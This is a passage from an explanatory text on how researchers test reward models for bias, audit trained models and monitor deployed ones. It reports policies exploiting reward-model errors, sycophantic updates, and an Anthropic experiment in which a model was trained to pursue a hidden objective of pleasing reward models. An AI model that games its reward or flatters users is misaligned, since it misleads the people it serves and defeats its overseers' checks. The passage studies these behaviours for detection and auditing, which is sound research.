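| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True ranking, scores squeezed together | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the policy more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the data, using one of the trained reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. Across the experiment, the correlation with early improvement was 0.83 for variance and 0.94 for an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from a handful of rewards, one of which the researchers built to demonstrate the effect. Accuracy matters more in longer training, because a policy eventually exploits the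 errors of an inaccurate reward model. When a reward model is only used to pick the best of several finished answers, a perfectly accurate one is always the best choice, whatever its variance.

The result also matters when testing for bias. A reward model might rank answers about labour unions in a slanted order but give them nearly equal scores, and a policy trained on it would learn little of the slant. Another might rank most answers correctly and still do damage through a few large gaps between scores. Accuracy doesn't measure those gaps, so a test for bias has to.

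### Pairs that differ in one trait

To measure a particular bias, researchers take many answers, make a second version of each that differs in only one trait, and compare the reward model's scores for the two versions. Fein and colleagues tested for padding and hedging this way.

Suppose that the version with the trait wins 560 of 1,000 pairs. If the reward model were indifferent, the expected number would be 500, with a standard error of

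√(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 15.8

The result is 60 wins above even, or 3.8 standard errors, which chance would almost never produce. But 56% sounds harmless, and the effect on a policy depends on the size of the score gap. Suppose the trait adds 0.3 points on average. At β = 0.1, the best policy's odds of showing the trait are multiplied by

e^(0.3 / 0.1) = e³ ≈ 20

If the starting model shows the trait in 5% of its answers, the trained one shows it in about 51%.

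The average can also hide which prompts the bias affects. If the trait adds 0.6 points on half the prompts and nothing on the other half, the average is still 0.3. The best policy would then show the trait about 96% of the time on the first half and 5% on the second. Separate figures for politics, health, relationships and so on are therefore more useful than a single figure for the whole set.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that reward models can look neutral overall because opposite biases cancel out. Leading models tended to favour sentences that went against stereotypes about race and religion but preferred stereotyped sentences about gender and occupations, so their overall bias scores were near zero. Different tests of the same bias also gave conflicting results. Of the five reward models they studied most closely, the one that appeared least biased on one dataset had the strongest preference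 for gender stereotypes on another.

Some of these tests use tightly matched pairs. In one dataset, two sentences about a worker are identical except that one uses "he" and the other "she", so any difference in score must come from the pronoun. Other pairs are matched more loosely. When one continuation of a text was stereotyped and the other was irrelevant, four of the five reward models preferred the stereotyped one in 87–95% of pairs. That probably reflects a sensible penalty for irrelevant text more than a preference for stereotypes.

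The wording of the question can affect a test result even more than the reward model being tested. One large reward model scored the morally acceptable action above the unacceptable one only 39% of the time. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez changed the prompt to ask for what they were scoring, the figure rose to 99.6%. Reported alone, the first figure would have suggested a serious moral failing, although it was mostly due to a badly worded question.

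In longer texts, it's also hard to change only one trait. A language model asked to make an answer more confident may shorten it or drop a useful caveat. Wang and colleagues, who automated the search for biases, repeated their final tests with rewriting models from three companies, because a bias that appears with all three is less likely to come from how one model rewrites text.

Testing for some faults requires changing the prompt as well. Nobody can tell from a single favourable review of a poem whether the reviewer liked it or was flattering the author. Gaebler and colleagues therefore had the model answer a second prompt without the user's opinion, and checked whether its verdict changed. They tested for discrimination in the same way, by removing the details that showed which group a person belonged to.

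Detecting a small bias takes a large sample. With 1,000 pairs of responses, the response with a given trait has to score higher about 53% of the time for the difference from 50% to exceed two standard errors. Detecting a rate of 51% takes about 10,000 pairs. If researchers test 100 traits that have no effect, about five will still pass the two-standard-error threshold by chance, so testing many traits requires a stricter threshold.

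A matched test finds only the traits that someone thought to test, and a preference it finds may be reasonable. For example, adding emoji lowered the top Skywork model's score by 2.2 points on average in Wang and colleagues' tests, and many readers would also prefer the text without the added emoji.

### Searching for biases nobody suspected

The automated search by Wang and colleagues doesn't need a list of suspected biases, but it keeps only traits that its judge model rates poorly, so it can't find a bias that the judge shares. For example, if the judge and the reward model both overrate confident answers, the search won't find that bias.

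Testing only the first guesses would have missed that this Skywork model sometimes rewards triple spacing, which is why the search proceeds in rounds. The search started from the idea that the model might reward spelling mistakes, but these lowered the score by 0.40 points. Repeated words lowered it by 0.76. Extra spaces, the next variation, raised it by 0.91.

The same Skywork model averages 92.8% on RM-Bench, which tests for this kind of confusion between style and substance, but the search still found new examples. A fixed benchmark covers the weaknesses its makers knew about, and developers then train their models to avoid them.

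Such searches can require little data. *RewardExplainer* found six suspected biases from only 50 pairs of answers. Training data created from these suspected biases then made three reward models more resistant to superficial features while largely preserving their general accuracy.

Other methods examine the preference data before anyone trains a reward model on it. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) starts with choices people have already made and looks for a short list of principles that would reproduce them. This reverses the idea of a constitution, which uses written principles to produce choices.

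1. A language model reads the comparisons and proposes principles that might explain them, such as "prefer the more concise answer".
2. The method groups similar principles and keeps one from each group.
3. A language model uses each remaining principle to predict people's choices.
4. The principles that predict best form the constitution.

The resulting list of principles is easy to read, and a developer might be surprised by what is on it. But a principle can predict people's choices without being the reason for them. Several lists may also fit the same data about equally well.

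Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, let the categories come from the data. They turned each answer into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks such lists into a few recognisable parts, then learned 32 ways in which the two answers in a pair tend to differ. On average, only about four of these apply to any one pair. A language model gave each a description, such as "refuses user's request". Finally, the researchers estimated how each feature affected people's choices:

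P(a person chooses A over B) = σ(a + b·z + c·ℓ)

Here z is how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, ℓ is the difference in their lengths, and b measures how strongly the feature is associated with being chosen. Including ℓ keeps b from being larger just because the feature makes answers longer.

They applied this to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives some of the results. Each figure is the change in an answer's chance of winning when it has the feature.

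| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | uses headings, lists or bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
| Community Alignment | emphasises environmentally friendly options | −34 |
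| Reddit | uses slang or informal language | +7 |

LMArena is a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. Its users strongly dislike refusals, even when the alternative is toxic, while the labellers of HH-RLHF preferred answers that deflect unethical requests. Developers often mix datasets like these, so one reward model may be learning from people with opposite preferences. A developer would want to know about a leaning like the one found for environmentally friendly options before training, but it doesn't prove that people were hostile to environmental concerns. Someone who asks for a cheap weekend away may simply find those concerns irrelevant.

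These 32 features capture about two-thirds of what a full reward model can predict beyond chance. They are correlated with people's choices and may not have caused them, but Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature either way. Explanations written by a subset of the labellers give the features some independent support. About 60% of these explanations matched at least one feature active in that pair of answers, compared with 33% for features picked at random.

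This analysis shows a developer what to change, which a benchmark score does not. The researchers relabelled the LMArena comparisons in which people had voted against refusals of harmful requests. The resulting reward model's safety score on RewardBench 2 was 37% higher, and its overall performance did not decline.

### Training a policy and judging its answers

Every test described so far uses answers chosen in advance, but a policy in training writes its own and may find a weakness in the reward model that none of the test answers exposed. Developers can look for such weaknesses by using the reward model to pick the best of many answers, or by training a small policy against it.

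*BiasReducer* (Liu and colleagues, September 2026) tests a method for editing reward models. The method can choose edits for a new set of prompts without knowing which answers people preferred. Across five reward models, the full version raised average accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench from 52.5% to 60.8%. On a test built from real users' votes where style favored the answer users rejected, accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, which is a large gain but only brings the reward models up to the level of guessing.

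Those figures could not show whether a policy would behave better, so the researchers trained two small policies against one of the reward models, before and after editing. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the policies' answers. Lower scores are better for wordiness and sycophancy.

| Policy | Reward used in training | Quality (1–10) | Wordiness | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
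| Qwen3-4B | original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | none | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Training Qwen against the original reward model made its average answer 57 words longer but almost no better. Using the edited reward model avoided most of the extra length. For Llama, the edited reward model made no difference to quality but brought sycophancy below its starting level.

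Picking the best of many answers takes less work because it requires no further training, but it tests only mild optimisation. By the formula that Gao and colleagues used, choosing the best of 16 answers moves a policy a KL divergence of about 1.8 from its starting point, and choosing the best of 256 moves it about 4.5. Reinforcement learning can move it much further. Picking the best answer can also miss rare habits. If the starting model does something once in 1,000 answers, a set of 256 contains an example only about 23% of the time, so there is usually no example for the reward model to pick.

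A small policy can amplify a rare habit, but it may be unable to find exploits that a much more capable model would. Its results are also weak evidence of how the same reward model would affect a policy from another family, given Razin and colleagues' findings about variance.

The result also depends on who judges the answers. Claude Sonnet 5 is convenient, but a judge with the same preferences as the reward model would also give high scores to the answers that the reward model wrongly favours. If the aim is to serve human values, people are better judges, provided they have time to check facts and think about consequences. OpenAI's flattering update did well when users rated it with a quick thumbs-up. A more demanding trial would ask them again a week later whether the advice had been good. Such trials cost more, which is probably why they are rare.

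### Auditing the finished model

An audit examines a trained model for objectives that its developers did not intend. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that tested whether an audit could find a hidden objective, in this case pleasing reward models.

Researchers trained a language model on documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They then trained the model to exploit most of these biases. It also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, so it had learned something more general than the specific behaviors it was trained to show. The documents were fictional and are not evidence about the biases of real reward models. For example, they cite an Oxford study, supposedly published in *Nature* in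 December 2024, that does not exist.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three of them uncovered the objective. They searched the training data, studied the model's internal activity with sparse autoencoders, and tried unusual prompts to make it reveal what it was doing. The fourth team failed to find the objective; it could only send the model messages and had no access to its weights or training data.

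An audit like this can show that oddities which look unrelated, such as chocolate in a savoury recipe and a needless remark in a poem, serve the same objective. But the experiment favoured the auditors, because there was certainly something to find and the training data contained documents that described it explicitly. There would be no such documents for a real model that had gradually learned to produce what its grader rewards.

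A fault in a finished model may come from the base model or the fine-tuning data rather than the reward model. OpenAI used answers and scores from training to trace the goblins to their source, so a developer who wants to do the same has to keep old reward models and training records.

### Monitoring after release

Some faults are so rare that a test of reasonable size can easily miss them. In one version of ChatGPT, 35.2 of every 100,000 responses used the browser as a calculator, the highest rate of any version. A test of 2,000 responses would have had about an even chance of including no such case. OpenAI would have needed roughly 30,000 responses from each version to reliably distinguish that rate from the earlier version's 11.0 per 100,000, which is a large test but a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's daily use.

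Large numbers of answers also let a developer measure leanings too slight for users to notice. With about 20,000 answers from each of two versions, a developer could detect a rise from 50% to 51% in the share that favour one side of an issue. The comparison is fair only if both versions answer the same questions, because what people ask changes with the news. Someone must also have decided to measure that issue.

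Monitoring detects faulty answers only after people have received them. It is also poor at measuring harm that happens outside the conversation. Someone reading the log may see that a user was pleased with advice about a quarrel, but not that the quarrel got worse. After releasing an update that made its model flattering, OpenAI decided to test for sycophancy before each release, so at least one such check now happens early enough to prevent harm.

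### What outsiders can check

Anyone with enough computing power can run most of these tests on an open reward model, as researchers did with exhaustive token search. Christian and colleagues have published their code, data and reward models from different stages of training, so others can repeat their comparison of Llama and Gemma or try it with new base models.

Some developers of open assistants publish the model from both before and after preference training. Outsiders can then test the reward model indirectly by calculating an implicit reward from the two versions, as with DPO. This implicit reward combines the effects of the reward model with those of any other changes between the two versions, but calculating it requires no further help from the developer.

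Outsiders can test ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini only by questioning the finished assistant. They can show that it flatters people or favors one side, and repeat the test after each update, but they can't tell whether a reward model, the fine-tuning data or a hidden instruction is responsible. In the auditing experiment, the only team that failed was the one with this limited access.

The law does little to change this. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation of their training methods, main design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". That wording could include a reward model. Regulators can request the documentation, but the public gets only a summary of the training content. The Act does not require anyone to publish a reward model, its benchmark scores or the instructions given to labellers.

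Researchers have proposed two ways to make reward models more transparent, the first of which is a written account. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggested that developers publish a document stating what a system optimises for and why, and update it as the system changes. For a language model, the document could describe who made the comparisons and under what instructions, and give the results of matched tests on politics, religion and sycophancy. The most useful figure would be each score gap divided by β, because that ratio predicts how strongly training favours the trait, which neither number does alone.

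The other proposal is for companies to let researchers query their reward models. Interconnects called for this in 2023 and argued that it would give away less than selling access to the assistants themselves, whose answers competitors were already using to train their own models. Researchers could do a great deal of testing with queries alone, because benchmarks and matched tests need only scores, and even the automated search by Wang and colleagues works without access to the reward model's internals.

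Open access would also help people who want to exploit a reward model, for instance by writing text that an AI judge will overrate. A company could limit that risk by admitting only approved researchers and capping the number of queries. It would still have to accept that the researchers might publish an embarrassing result, such as the model giving a low score to an ordinary word for a group of people.
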